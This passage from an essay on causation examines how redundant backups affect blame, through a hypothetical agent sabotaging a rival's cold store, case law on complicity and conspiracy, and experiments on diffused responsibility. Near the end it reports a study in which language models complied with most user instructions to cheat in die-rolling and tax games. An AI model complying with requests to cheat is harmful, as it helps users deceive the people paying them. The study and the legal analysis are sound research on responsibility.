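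Legislatures can do the same by statute. *Egelhoff Again*, an article on a Montana murder case, quotes a statute under which voluntary intoxication "may not be taken into consideration" when a jury decides whether the defendant had a required mental state. The Supreme Court upheld the statute 5–4 in 1996. Justice Ginsburg, one of the five, read it as redefining the mental element of the crime. On her reading, Montana had changed what prosecutors had to prove, not excused them from proving it, and had done so publicly and in advance, which is all the legality principle requires. A legislature could redefine causation in the same way.

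Some philosophers think such rules are unjust even when lawful. Tiffany argues in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* that substituting the fault in getting drunk for a missing state of mind violates the principle that fault and act must occur at the same time. He extends the argument to moral theories that trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. Even if he is right, the objection doesn't apply to the cold store. The agent intends to spoil the stock when it cuts the power, so we don't need to rely on any fault in its earlier decision to install the timer.

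Finkelstein and Katz object that contrivance should not affect causation. They infer this from their point about the epileptic driver, that causation doesn't depend on what a defendant knows. They grant that proximate cause is partly a normative idea, but deny that this makes it depend on what the defendant was thinking. The plan-level test is mostly consistent with this view, because who installed the timer is as much an outward fact as whether the timer works. The agent's state of mind matters only for excluding acts that belonged to no plan, such as the sale of the thermostat.

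The wording of the Model Penal Code allows such a test. Under section 2.03, conduct must be a but-for cause of the result, but section 1.13 defines "conduct" to include, where relevant, a series of acts. A court could therefore treat installing the timer and cutting the power as one piece of conduct. Without that conduct the stock would have survived, so the prosecution would have proved causation in the ordinary way. A defence lawyer would contest this reading, since the Code doesn't specify when a series of acts is relevant. Still, the reading shows that a court might hold the agent liable without extending *actio libera in causa*.

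### The man who buys a painting to destroy it

Any rule against contrivance can go too far. Finkelstein and Katz describe a man who sees a painting he hates in a shop, buys it and destroys it. If he had destroyed it while it hung in the shop, he would have been guilty of damaging someone else's property. He bought it first so that destroying it would not be that crime. Nobody thinks he should be convicted. Yet on the traditional view of contrived defences, as Finkelstein and Katz read it, he created the conditions of his own defence just as the man who drank in order to kill did. They base their complaint that Hruschka's theory has no clear limits on the same case.

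Leo Katz, one of the two, had already written a book in favour of contrivance. In *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996) he coined the word "avoision" for conduct that lies, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, "in the limbo between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion". Christopher quotes him as calling it "a perfectly moral thing to do", and as comparing lawyers who look for such opportunities to Jesuits and Talmudists. The Boston Fed's *From Our Bookshelf* (1999) repeats one of his puzzles. A rich shoemaker wants to give his son $1,000 a year and deduct it from his taxes, but gifts are not deductible. His lawyer suggests that he give his son $10,000 and then borrow it back at 10 per cent. He will then pay his son $1,000 a year as interest, which a tax code may allow him to deduct.

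According to World of Books' summary of *Ill-Gotten Gains*, Katz argues that final outcomes matter surprisingly little in both law and conscience, but how we reach them does matter. This is a serious defence of loopholes, because if the route matters morally, someone who reaches the same outcome by a permitted route has done something different and shouldn't be treated as though he had taken the forbidden one. The art hater, for example, has bought a painting, unlike a vandal.

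But the same argument works against the agent with the timer. That agent took the forbidden route when it cut off a rival's power by hand, just as it would have done without a backup. Its excuse is that another route would have led to the same outcome. Someone who believes that routes matter more than outcomes has little reason to accept that excuse.

One way to separate innocent from culpable avoidance is to ask whether the arrangement removes the reason for the prohibition. The law against destroying other people's property protects owners, and the shop gave up its claim to the painting when it took the money. The buyer then had an owner's rights, which long included the right to destroy the property. *Black's Law Dictionary* defined an owner as someone who may "spoil or destroy" his property, within legal limits, until its editors dropped those words in 1999 (Strahilevitz 2005, *The Right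 To Destroy*). If a law also protects someone besides the owner, buying the thing does not remove the reason for the prohibition. For example, a 1990 federal statute lets some American artists prevent the intentional destruction of a work "of recognized stature", even by its owner.

The same question sorts other cases reasonably well. Open Library's description of Katz's book mentions film-makers who add an important social message to a sexually explicit film so that it no longer counts as obscene. If the law exempts such films for the sake of their message, the film-makers have met the purpose of the exemption when the message is substantial, but not when it is a few lines of token dialogue. O's plane ticket exposed her enemy to no more danger than any other passenger faces, so she did nothing that the law of homicide is meant to prevent, however ugly her hopes were. The smuggler who takes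 care not to look in the compartment brings in just as much marijuana as one who looks. Installing a timer likewise does nothing for the rival, who still loses all the stock without having agreed to it.

Christopher's worry about honest people still applies wherever the same outward behaviour can be innocent or evasive. American legislators have dealt with it in the law on cash deposits by making the offence depend on purpose. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to split a larger sum into smaller transactions to evade the report, even though each transaction would be lawful by itself. A shopkeeper who banks $9,000 every evening because that is what she took that day commits no offence.

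In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler with a large casino debt bought several cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000, at different banks. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the jury did not have to find that he knew it was illegal to divide up the money. The majority noted that people may keep transactions small for innocent reasons, such as fear of burglary. Congress removed the knowledge requirement within the year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report. The statute is close to a plan-level test with the condition about intention that is needed to exclude the thermostat.

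Honest people have less to fear from a rule that disregards self-made backups. It matters only after someone has done a harmful act of a kind the law forbids and the harm has followed. A person trying to obey the law will rarely have set up a second way of causing the same harm to the same victim. The exceptions are mostly people like the demolition firm at the wrong address, and they should be answerable for what they destroyed.

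### When the alternative is another wrong

English courts have refused to count a defendant's own alternative wrongdoing when applying a but-for test. The leading case is *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (House of Lords, 1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital had two episodes of serious breathing trouble. The nurses called a doctor each time, but none came. His breathing later failed, his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that a doctor should have attended. It argued that attendance would have made no difference, because only a tube in the boy's airway would have saved him and the doctor said she would not have inserted one.

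On causation, Lord Browne-Wilkinson asked what the doctor would have done if she had attended and, if she would not have inserted the tube, whether that would have been negligent. If it would have been, the authority was liable, because a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that he would have gone on to commit another breach of duty. The authority had conceded this point at trial, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson stated it as a general principle. The claim still failed because expert witnesses had given defensible reasons for not inserting the tube, so deciding against it would not have been a breach.

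The Court of Appeal followed this reasoning in *Robbins v Bexley* (2013). Roots from poplars on council land had damaged a woman's house, and the council had not done enough to control the trees. It could not defend itself by arguing that any pruning it would have done would have been too light to prevent the damage. Inadequate pruning would have been a further breach of the same duty, so the court had to ask what adequate work would have achieved.

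In the cold store case, the principle determines what replaces the act we remove. If we remove only the cut at noon, the timer would still have cut the power. But the agent had no right to install the timer, so we remove that too. The stock then survives, which makes the cut at noon a but-for cause of the loss. The same reasoning covers an agent that has no timer but would have come back to prop the doors open. It doesn't cover a storm that would have caused the loss anyway, because the storm is not a breach by the agent. In that case a court has to rely on the rules about preemption.

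*Bolitho* thus falls between actualism and possibilism. Like an actualist, the court considers what the defendant would actually have done, provided that conduct would have been lawful. If it would have been a breach, the court replaces it with what he ought to have done. In the terms used earlier, D follows the equation if coming back would have been innocent, and we set it to 0 if it would have been wrong. The rule applies whether or not the agent planned anything, so it treats a doctor who would have been careless the same way as an agent that built a timer. It also covers the demolition firm, even if the firm honestly mistook the address, because fitting a second charge to someone else's house is a wrong against the owner.

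The principle discounts a backup because the backup is wrongful, not merely because the defendant created it. A defendant may therefore rely on a *lawful* alternative of his own. In *Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the British government had held foreign prisoners after their sentences ended, under a secret and unlawful policy. It could lawfully have detained the same people under its published policy, and would have done so. The Supreme Court still held the government liable for false imprisonment, because detaining someone without lawful authority is false imprisonment even if it causes no further harm. But the two men who brought the case received only nominal damages, because they would have been lawfully detained anyway.

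### Evidence the police would have found anyway

American criminal procedure has a rule about backups for cases where the state is the wrongdoer. Courts normally exclude evidence that the police obtained unlawfully. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed an exception for evidence that the police would inevitably have discovered by lawful means. A detective had violated a murder suspect's right to a lawyer by persuading him to lead officers to a child's body. About 200 volunteers were searching the area at the time and were due to reach the place where the body lay. The Court reasoned that excluding the evidence would leave the prosecution worse off than if the detective had acted properly. It required prosecutors to show only that lawful discovery was more likely than not.

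The restriction to lawful means has the same effect as the principle in *Bolitho*. If the detective could show only that a colleague was about to burgle the suspect's house and find a map, the exception would not apply. The Court did not require prosecutors to prove that the officers had acted in good faith, partly because an officer who is tempted to break the rules will rarely be able to work out beforehand whether the evidence would turn up anyway. That may be true of a detective who doesn't know how a search will go, but someone who sets up the alternative himself can work this out, and he is the person most likely to exploit the exception.

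Later courts had to decide how much of the lawful alternative must already exist. The hardest cases involve officers who searched without a warrant and then argued that they could easily have got one. In *United States v. Mejia* (1995), a federal appeals court refused to apply the exception to officers who had grounds for a warrant but never tried to get one. Otherwise, the warrant requirement would mean little whenever the police had a good case. Some other courts have accepted the argument when convinced that a warrant would have followed. Several have also required that the police were already pursuing the lawful alternative when the misconduct occurred. New York's highest court went further in *People v. Stith* (1987) and refused to apply the exception to evidence obtained in the unlawful search itself.

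A requirement of active pursuit helps against backups that lawyers think of afterwards, but not against those a party prepares beforehand, and it may even encourage such preparation. *Murray v. United States* (1988), which concerns the related rule on independent sources, shows how this can happen. Federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana and left. They then obtained a warrant without mentioning the break-in, and went back to seize the bales. The Supreme Court held that the evidence was admissible if what the agents saw had neither prompted them to seek the warrant nor influenced the magistrate who issued it. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that this would encourage officers to search first and apply for a warrant only if they found something.

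The agents in *Murray* created their own backup, the warrant, and the Court was prepared to let them use it. This is defensible if the warrant really was independent, because warrants are required so that a magistrate can assess the grounds for a search, and a magistrate had done so. The cold store case has no such safeguard, since nobody with authority over the rival's stock approved the timer, and its only relevant function was to destroy the stock if the agent did not do so by hand. Marshall's objection still matters when drafting an exception for independent alternatives, because a party that knows the test in advance will try to make its alternative look independent.

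### Profiting from one's own wrong

Lawyers often trace refusals of this kind to an old maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong, but some of the rules they associate with it don't require a wrong. A contract normally ends if an unforeseen event makes it impossible to perform, unless the party relying on the event brought it about. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company operating five trawlers received only three of the fishing licences it needed. It gave them to three of the boats and claimed that its hire of one of the others had become impossible. The Privy Council rejected the claim because the company had chosen which boats to leave without a licence, although it was entitled to make that choice. Similarly, under article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state cannot plead necessity if it has contributed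 to the situation. According to the commentary, the contribution must be substantial rather than incidental, a threshold that would be useful for mixed cases such as the storm-damaged power line that the agent loosened further. But all these rules stop a party from using a plea to escape an obligation. *Bolitho* is a closer precedent for the timer because the refusal there is part of the test of causation itself.

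## What if the backup is another person?

Instead of installing a timer, the agent at the cold store could leave the work to other people. Suppose it pays the night watchman to throw the main switch at noon, and pays an electrician to disconnect the supply line at the same moment. Both men do it, and the stock spoils. If W and E stand for their acts, the equation is:

S = W or E

If only one of the two men, the watchman or the electrician, had acted, the stock would still have spoiled. Withholding one payment would have kept only one of them at home, so neither payment made a difference. A but-for test applied to each of the four acts separately therefore clears the watchman, the electrician and the agent that hired them.

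Under a plan-level test, the agent is still responsible, because neither man would have acted if the agent had paid neither. But the test doesn't make the men responsible, because each did only one thing and, for him, the other was a found backup. The arrangement therefore protects the men better than it protects the agent, which gives them one more reason to take the job. Lawyers have several ways to hold a member of a criminal group liable without showing that the group needed him.

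### Help that made no difference

Under the doctrine of complicity, a person who intentionally helps or encourages a crime is guilty of that crime. Some theorists stretch the doctrine to cover a lone defendant who helps his later self, but this section concerns two separate people. The Alabama Supreme Court's 1894 decision in *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge* is a well-known American case on how much the help must matter.

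Four armed men named Skelton rode out of Scottsboro after Robert Ross, who had had an affair with a sister of three of them. Judge John Tally was married to another sister. He waited at the telegraph office to see whether anyone would warn Ross, and a relative of Ross's did wire a warning to Stevenson, eighteen miles away. Tally then telegraphed the operator at Stevenson, a friend of his, "Do not let the party warned get away." He had the words "say nothing" added. The operator saw a carriage coming and thought Ross was in it, but did not deliver the warning. The Skeltons opened fire from hiding places near the station, and one of them came up behind Ross and shot him dead.

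The state sought to remove Tally from office for his part in the murder. The court held that he had not encouraged the killers, because they knew nothing of his vigil or his telegram. He was therefore guilty only if he had given them practical help. The court said that such help need not be a but-for cause of the death. It is enough that the help made the killing easier or deprived the victim of "a single chance of life", even if he would almost certainly not have taken that chance. If Ross had received the warning, he might have driven on, or run for a nearby hotel at the first shot. He would also have known that four men were after him. Instead, he took cover from the three who had fired, and the fourth killed him. The court found Tally guilty and removed him from the bench.

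This reasoning drops the but-for test for the death but keeps it for the lost chance. One judge dissented partly because he was not convinced that the operator would have delivered the warning in time if Tally had sent nothing. An organiser could exploit the test for the lost chance by arranging a second message. If two friends of the Skeltons had each telegraphed the operator, and either message alone would have kept him quiet, neither sender would have deprived Ross of a chance that the other had left him.

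The Model Penal Code deals with this by counting failed help as complicity. According to the treatise section *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, a person with the required state of mind is an accomplice if he solicits the crime, or if he "aids, agrees to aid, or attempts to aid" in planning or committing it. Both senders attempted to aid, so both are accomplices. According to the Code's official commentary, this may go beyond earlier law, but the drafters saw no need to distinguish attempted from effective help once the crime has taken place. Some legislatures have adopted the idea, including Montana's, whose statute, quoted in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, also covers a person who "attempts to aid".

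A recruit who only waits can be an accomplice to a harm he did nothing physically to bring about. The Alabama Supreme Court accepted that someone who agrees to stand by, ready to help if necessary, is guilty even if the murder would have happened without him, because his readiness gives the killer confidence. But the killer has to know he is there. If an organiser keeps its recruits from knowing about each other, it is much harder to treat them as each other's accomplices, though the organiser remains an accomplice of both.

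However, an accomplice shares in somebody else's crime, so someone else must have committed one. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Report 22* follows the usual rule, under which a court may convict an accomplice even if the alleged perpetrator was acquitted, provided the prosecution proves that the offence took place. The agent can therefore still be convicted if the watchman was acquitted only because his jury disbelieved a witness. But complicity relaxes only the link required between the helper and the perpetrator, not the link required between the perpetrator and the harm. If the offence consists in causing the loss, and a strict but-for rule clears both men, there is no offence for the agent to share in. Courts avoid this result because they already treat each of two sufficient causes as a cause.

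Oddly, the agent might be worse off under a but-for rule if its helpers were innocent. The Code makes a person accountable for the conduct of an innocent person whom he causes to act. If the agent had told both men that it owned the cold store, their acts would count as its own, and without those acts the stock would have survived.

### Agreements and joint conduct

Conspiracy law avoids the question of causation by making the agreement itself an offence, though often only once a member has taken some step to carry it out. The agent and the watchman are guilty of conspiracy whether or not the stock spoils. Prosecutors seldom have a written agreement, and under *Chapline v. State*, a 1906 Arkansas decision, they don't need to prove that the conspirators met. A jury may infer a conspiracy when people pursued the same unlawful aim and each did a part, so that acts that looked independent were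 in fact connected.

Under American federal law, someone who joins a conspiracy can be convicted both of the conspiracy and of any reasonably foreseeable crime that another member commits to further it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Pinkerton v. United States* (Justice Douglas, 1946), after prosecutors charged two brothers, Walter and Daniel Pinkerton, with ten tax offences and one conspiracy. Justice Rutledge, who dissented in part, pointed out that Walter alone had committed the tax offences. Nobody had shown that Daniel took part in them, helped with them or knew of them, and he was in prison for other crimes when Walter committed some of them. The Court nevertheless upheld Daniel's convictions. Under its rule, the prosecution doesn't have to show that a defendant's agreement made any difference to what his partner did.

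An organiser that deals with its recruits separately can limit their liability. *Kotteakos v. United States*, decided the same day as *Pinkerton*, concerned a broker who had obtained fraudulent loans for many unconnected clients. The Court treated these as several conspiracies, like a wheel that has spokes but no rim. By this reasoning, the watchman does not answer for what the electrician did if neither knew of the other. The agent, at the hub, belongs to both conspiracies. But *Pinkerton* has the same gap as complicity, because it only lets a court attribute one member's crime to another. If a but-for rule means that nobody committed the crime of causing the loss, there is no such crime to attribute.

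Tort law handles this gap better. Under its concerted-action rule, people who carry out a wrongful plan together are each liable for the resulting harm, whoever physically caused it. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two men raced their cars on a public road in Delaware, and one hit an oncoming car. The other stopped without hitting anyone, but the state's supreme court held him liable too because both had taken part in the race.

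Once we treat the conduct as joint, the only but-for question left is whether the harm would have happened without it. The stock would have survived if nobody had carried out the scheme, so each participant is liable for the loss. This in effect applies the plan-level test to several people. Grouping their acts is better justified than grouping the acts of strangers, as Parfit once did, because these people decided to act together. But if the organiser keeps the two recruits apart, it is harder to show that they shared a plan.

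### From two recruits to eight thousand

Stewart tests these ideas on mass crimes, which may involve thousands of people. About 8,000 Allied airmen helped bomb Dresden in February 1945, and no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Similarly, if a company's board of fifteen votes 9–6 to do business with the apartheid government of South Africa, no single vote is decisive. The militia leader Thomas Lubanga faced charges of recruiting child soldiers in the first case the International Criminal Court decided. His lawyer argued that the soldiers who had made him leader did not need him.

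International judges have two formulas for such cases, and Stewart rejects both. The first requires each person who jointly commits a crime to have made an "essential contribution", but hardly anyone in a mass crime does, and no member of a firing squad does. Under the second, an accomplice's help need not be a but-for cause, but it "must have made a difference". Stewart finds this close to meaningless, because nobody can contribute to a result without causing it. The Alabama court's reasoning suggests a partial answer, which is that help can make a difference by reducing a victim's chances, even if it doesn't change what happens to him. That works for a telegram to one operator, but one bomber among hundreds may not have changed anyone's chances appreciably.

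He then compares two theories of causation. National courts usually apply the but-for test to a finer description of the harm. Critics say this makes almost anything a cause. They also say it is circular, because we can only tell which details to include if we already know what the causes were. The NESS test does better with the airmen and the board. If fourteen of the fifteen directors vote in favour, each of the fourteen belongs to some set of eight that was enough to carry the motion. The test also rules out Lubanga's argument, because a replacement who never acted was not part of what actually happened. But Stewart complains that its supporters don't explain why it should matter that the harm came through Lubanga if someone else would certainly have done the same.

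He also worries that the sufficient sets could become enormous. For example, demand for electronics before Christmas 2001 raised the price of coltan, a mineral mined in eastern Congo, by 1,000 per cent, and militias fought over the mines. The NESS test might make every buyer a cause of the resulting atrocities. Stewart reaches no definite solution, but he thinks it is too early to give up on individual responsibility, and he denies that blaming the organisation would excuse its members.

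Most of Stewart's cases are hard because the participants, unlike our organiser, did not arrange for one another to be there. The recruits are more like those participants. Stewart borrows the philosopher Jonathan Glover's point that refusing to join an inevitable harm can have bad side effects. A pilot who dropped his bombs on empty fields might have faced a court martial and left his family without his pay, and the city would still have burned. Our organiser can deliberately create the same pressure by telling each recruit about the other and then offering good money.

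### Responsibility for another person's choice

The agent might also say that the watchman made his own free choice. The legal rule that a later voluntary act breaks the link between an earlier act and the harm would support this. When the later act is another person's, the rule is called the autonomy doctrine. Blomberg (2023) argues in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* that the doctrine is wrong as a claim about morality.

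His main example is about Stringer, who wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, thinking there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely does so. In the comparison case, Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, with the same probability of success, and kills him.

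Blomberg starts from the claim that we directly control very little, perhaps only our decisions and bodily movements. If we are responsible for anything further, it is because our movements caused it in roughly the way we intended and foresaw. Stringer moves only his finger when he shoots and only his lips when he talks to Omar, and in both cases the killing depends on what the gun or Omar then does. He intends and foresees the death equally in both cases, so Blomberg concludes that he can be fully to blame for it either way. Omar is fully to blame as well, because blaming one person more does not require blaming another less. The argument assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck, and Blomberg accepts that it will not persuade anyone who denies this.

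One objection is that Stringer's control was too fragile, because Omar could easily have done something else, for example if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg replies that what matters is whether Stringer foresaw how the death would come about. Someone who murders with an absurdly elaborate machine is still a murderer, even if the machine could easily have jammed. Blomberg also imagines that Stringer would have shot Mouzone himself if Omar had failed. This backup makes Mouzone's death less fragile, but it doesn't necessarily make Omar's killing of him less fragile.

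That distinction matters for an organiser with two recruits. If Stringer had also told a second avenger, Mouzone would have died whether or not Stringer spoke to Omar, but without that conversation Omar would not have killed him. Likewise, the watchman would have left the switch alone if nobody had paid him. If an organiser can be responsible for what its recruits do, as well as for the outcome, hiring a second recruit doesn't remove its responsibility for what the first one does. The but-for problem remains only at the last step, from the switch to the stock, where Blomberg's principle needs a test of causation that works when there are two sufficient causes.

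Blomberg also defends the moral claim with two variations on the example. Most people would blame Stringer if he had ordered a subordinate to kill Mouzone or tricked Omar with forged evidence. Blomberg thinks orders and lies matter mainly because they show what Stringer intended and could foresee, and Stringer might have foreseen just as much when telling the truth. Blomberg grants that the autonomy doctrine may still be good legal policy, because a court can seldom be sure what someone in Stringer's position foresaw.

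### Punishing people for what they barely influenced

Critics often object that all these doctrines punish minor participants for harms they hardly affected. Rutledge called the judgment against Daniel Pinkerton a dangerous precedent. The Model Penal Code's drafters rejected the *Pinkerton* rule, objecting that it would be disproportionate to hold every member of a large conspiracy liable for crimes he did not influence at all.

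English judges retreated from a similar rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Ameen Jogee shouted encouragement from outside a house while his friend stabbed a man to death inside. For three decades, courts had convicted people of murder if they joined in one crime and foresaw that a companion might commit murder while committing it. The Supreme Court held that this was an error. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention. At his retrial, a jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead.

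But the court repeated that once prosecutors have proved encouragement or assistance, they need not prove that it had any effect. It gave the example of a crowd of supporters urging the attacker on, where nobody could show that any one voice made a difference. If prosecutors had to show this, each person in the crowd could point to the others, as the soldiers in a firing squad do. The decision therefore protects people who did not mean to help with the crime, but does not change the legal position of someone who organises a redundant scheme.

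Another response is to punish the act of helping itself. Yeager (1996) traces this proposal to short articles by Richard Buxton and J. R. Spencer, who recommended treating complicity as an inchoate offence, one that is complete even if the intended harm never happens. Parliament created offences of encouraging or assisting crime in the Serious Crime Act 2007, though it kept ordinary complicity too. Backups are irrelevant to such offences. This seems a fair description of what a minor helper did, but it understates what an organiser did when everyone it hired carried out the job.

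### Using a stranger's plan

Suppose instead that the agent learns that a driver with a grudge is going to cut the supply line at noon, says nothing to him, and throws the main switch at the same moment. They have no agreement, so there is no conspiracy or concerted action. The agent hasn't helped or encouraged the driver, who doesn't know it exists. Even the generous inference in *Chapline v. State* fails, because the two acts are not connected. A plan-level test doesn't help either, since each of them is a found backup for the other. Under a but-for rule both escape liability, even though the agent chose noon for that reason.

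English tort law offers one way to close this gap. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a careless driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot the same leg, which surgeons then had to amputate. The House of Lords held that the driver still had to pay for the lasting disability, since otherwise neither wrongdoer would have been liable for it. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982), an employer was liable for a man's back injury, but the Lords ended that liability from the point when an unrelated disease disabled him. They also criticised the reasoning in *Baker*, so the contrast between the cases is not secure. If it holds, a defendant can limit his liability by pointing to a disease but not to another person's wrong. That rule would cover the driver with a grudge. It would also reject Viktor Bout's excuse, although he had not arranged for anyone to replace him.

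In a harder variation, the agent does create the backups, but only by telling the truth. It tells the watchman that the rival has been cheating him of his wages, and tells the electrician something equally true and infuriating. As the agent expected, each man independently decides to ruin the stock at noon. Blomberg says Stringer would escape liability in every legal system he knows of, and the agent has done to two people what Stringer did to one. A plan-level test would catch the agent, because the stock would have survived without the two conversations. But the test would have to count other people's free choices among the consequences of what the agent told them. Blomberg defends counting them this way, though the autonomy doctrine rules it out.

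## Do people build such excuses, and do others accept them?

An organiser who hires both a watchman and an electrician lets each man think that the stock will spoil whether or not he takes part. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, measured how much such a thought weakens people's restraint. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to have healthy mice gassed. 124 people decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 were put in groups of eight, each with eight mice, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Members chose simultaneously, and each member's payment depended only on his or her own choice. The group setting resembles the cold store with live backups, except that each member's backups were seven strangers.

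People in groups took the money more often than people deciding alone (58.6 against 46.0 per cent, p = 0.04). Every group lost all its mice. Falk and colleagues also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, because one more refusal could save the mice only in that case. The less likely people thought this was, the more often they took the money (rank correlation −0.54).

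A short calculation explains why. Suppose that the €10 is worth 1 to a participant, that the deaths cost the participant c, and that p is the probability that the other seven refuse. Taking the money yields 1 − c. Refusing yields −(1 − p)c on average, because the mice still die unless the others refuse too. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore takes the money if

c ≤ 1/p

A person deciding alone is certain to prevent the death by refusing (p = 1), so they refuse if the death matters more to them than the money. If p is 0.1, the deaths have to matter more than ten times as much as the money. An agent with a 90 per cent reliable timer would apply the same tenfold discount if it treated the timer as these participants treated seven strangers. But nobody in the experiment chose to join a group or wrote its rule, so the results don't tell us whether people extend the discount to backups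 they made. Some people ignored the discount, since 17.9 per cent of those who thought their refusal had no chance of saving the mice still refused.

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took €10 rather than donate €15. In groups where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation, 58.3 per cent took the money. When the groups played again, knowing that their first donation was lost, that share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In a third version, group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices. About a third took the money in the first round while the donation was still intact, compared with about 95 per cent once someone had destroyed it.

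People who want the money may persuade themselves that others will take it too. To check this, Falk and colleagues paid 87 outsiders to estimate the same probability for the charity groups. The outsiders' estimates were close to the participants', and both groups greatly overestimated how often one person's choice would matter. Dispensability still may not have been the only motive. Someone who expects the rest of the group to go home with €10 may not want to be the only one without it, a motive that the owner of a timer doesn't have.

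The mice were surplus stock from animal research, and the laboratory would have gassed them all if there had been no experiment. Participants learned this only afterwards. Refusing the money did save a mouse, so the laboratory's plan wasn't a backup that would have killed it anyway. But a participant who had known about the plan might have argued that taking the money left the mouse no worse off than if the experiment had never taken place.

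People can also act more selfishly even when a but-for test would hold all of them responsible. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a "dictator game", in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. The dictator could take $6 and leave $1, or split the money $5 each. About three quarters chose the even split. In another version, two dictators faced one recipient, who got $1 only if both dictators chose the selfish option. About two thirds now chose selfishly, although there were only about twenty dictators in each version. When both did so, each was a but-for cause of the unfair result, because either could have prevented it by choosing the even split. Before choosing, though, each could hope that the other would be generous.

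### Do people look for an excuse?

In the best-known experiment by Dana and colleagues, dictators could choose to stay ignorant. They saw their own payoffs but not the recipient's, which might or might not conflict with theirs, and they could reveal the recipient's payoffs for free by clicking a button. A little under half did not click. Among dictators whose interests did conflict with the recipient's, fewer than four in ten chose the fair option, about half the share who chose it when both sets of payoffs were visible from the start.

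Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. Vu and colleagues pooled the later studies in 2023 and found that about 40 per cent of participants avoided the information. The rate varies, and in a similar experiment by Lind and colleagues 78 per cent of dictators chose to look. Those who don't look have created their own excuse, like the driver who took care not to find out what was in his car. But they have only left themselves uninformed, and the recipient's loss still depends entirely on their choice.

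*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech, 2016) reports an earlier version of the mouse study, in which people could weaken their own connection to the harm more directly. Each of 110 participants chose the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that a mouse would die, and received that percentage of €20. The 31.8 per cent who chose a probability between those extremes never learned what happened to the mouse. They took 42 seconds on average to decide, compared with 25 for those who saved the mouse for certain and 30 for those who had it killed for certain. The mouse was saved for certain by 30.9 per cent of participants, compared with 42.7 per cent of a separate group who had to choose between certain death and certain survival with the same €20 at stake. That difference was only weakly significant (p < 0.1).

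Falk and Szech think that many of these people were using uncertainty as an excuse. That may be true, but a person who chooses 30 per cent also gives the mouse a better chance than one who chooses 100, and may simply want some of the money and some safety for the mouse. A backup, by contrast, makes the harm more certain while making each act look less important. Falk and Szech's later paper with Neuber leaves out the treatment in which people chose the odds.

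People may also get deniability from a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people roll a die ten times in private and paid them one to six cents a roll, according to the number reported. When people reported for themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others had to give the reporting to a machine:

| How the participant instructed the machine | Honest participants |
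|---|---|
| Stating what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train it on | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to tell the machine how to cheat. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whatever the interface. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as those in the first experiment, so participants still took advantage of a vague interface when they had one. A supplementary study found clearer signs that people seek out ways to cheat. Participants who picked an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than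 a fully dishonest person.

An organiser also needs helpers who will follow instructions. In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 60 per cent of such instructions in a tax-reporting game and about 95 per cent in the die game. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have all been superseded, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. Explicit prohibitions lowered compliance, most when the researchers added them to the end of the user's instructions. *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, a study registered in 2026, is designed to test language models in the hidden-information game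 as well, with at least 40 runs for each condition.

### Do observers accept the excuse?

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) used punishment to measure how people assign responsibility. Each group of four had 20 points. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to himself and player B and 1 to each of two receivers. He could also hand the choice to B, who gained just as much from the unfair division. One receiver could then spend a point to remove up to seven points from the other players. In the main version, with 144 participants, receivers said in advance what they would do in each case.

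When A chose the unfair division himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and B chose it, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. A therefore avoided most of the punishment by delegating, even though everyone could see that he had chosen to delegate. Dictators seem to have anticipated this, since 17 per cent delegated when receivers could not punish and 56 per cent when they could. In a version with ten rounds, receivers did not become harsher towards delegators, and delegation grew more common.

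Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. Each player's share is the amount by which his move raised the probability of the unfair result, divided by the total increase from all the players' moves. In the main version, 14 of 36 groups ended with the unfair division, so its probability at the start was about 0.39. When A delegated, B chose unfairly 40 per cent of the time. If we use these frequencies as the receivers' expectations, A's share after an unfair choice by B is

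(0.40 − 0.39)/(1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.02

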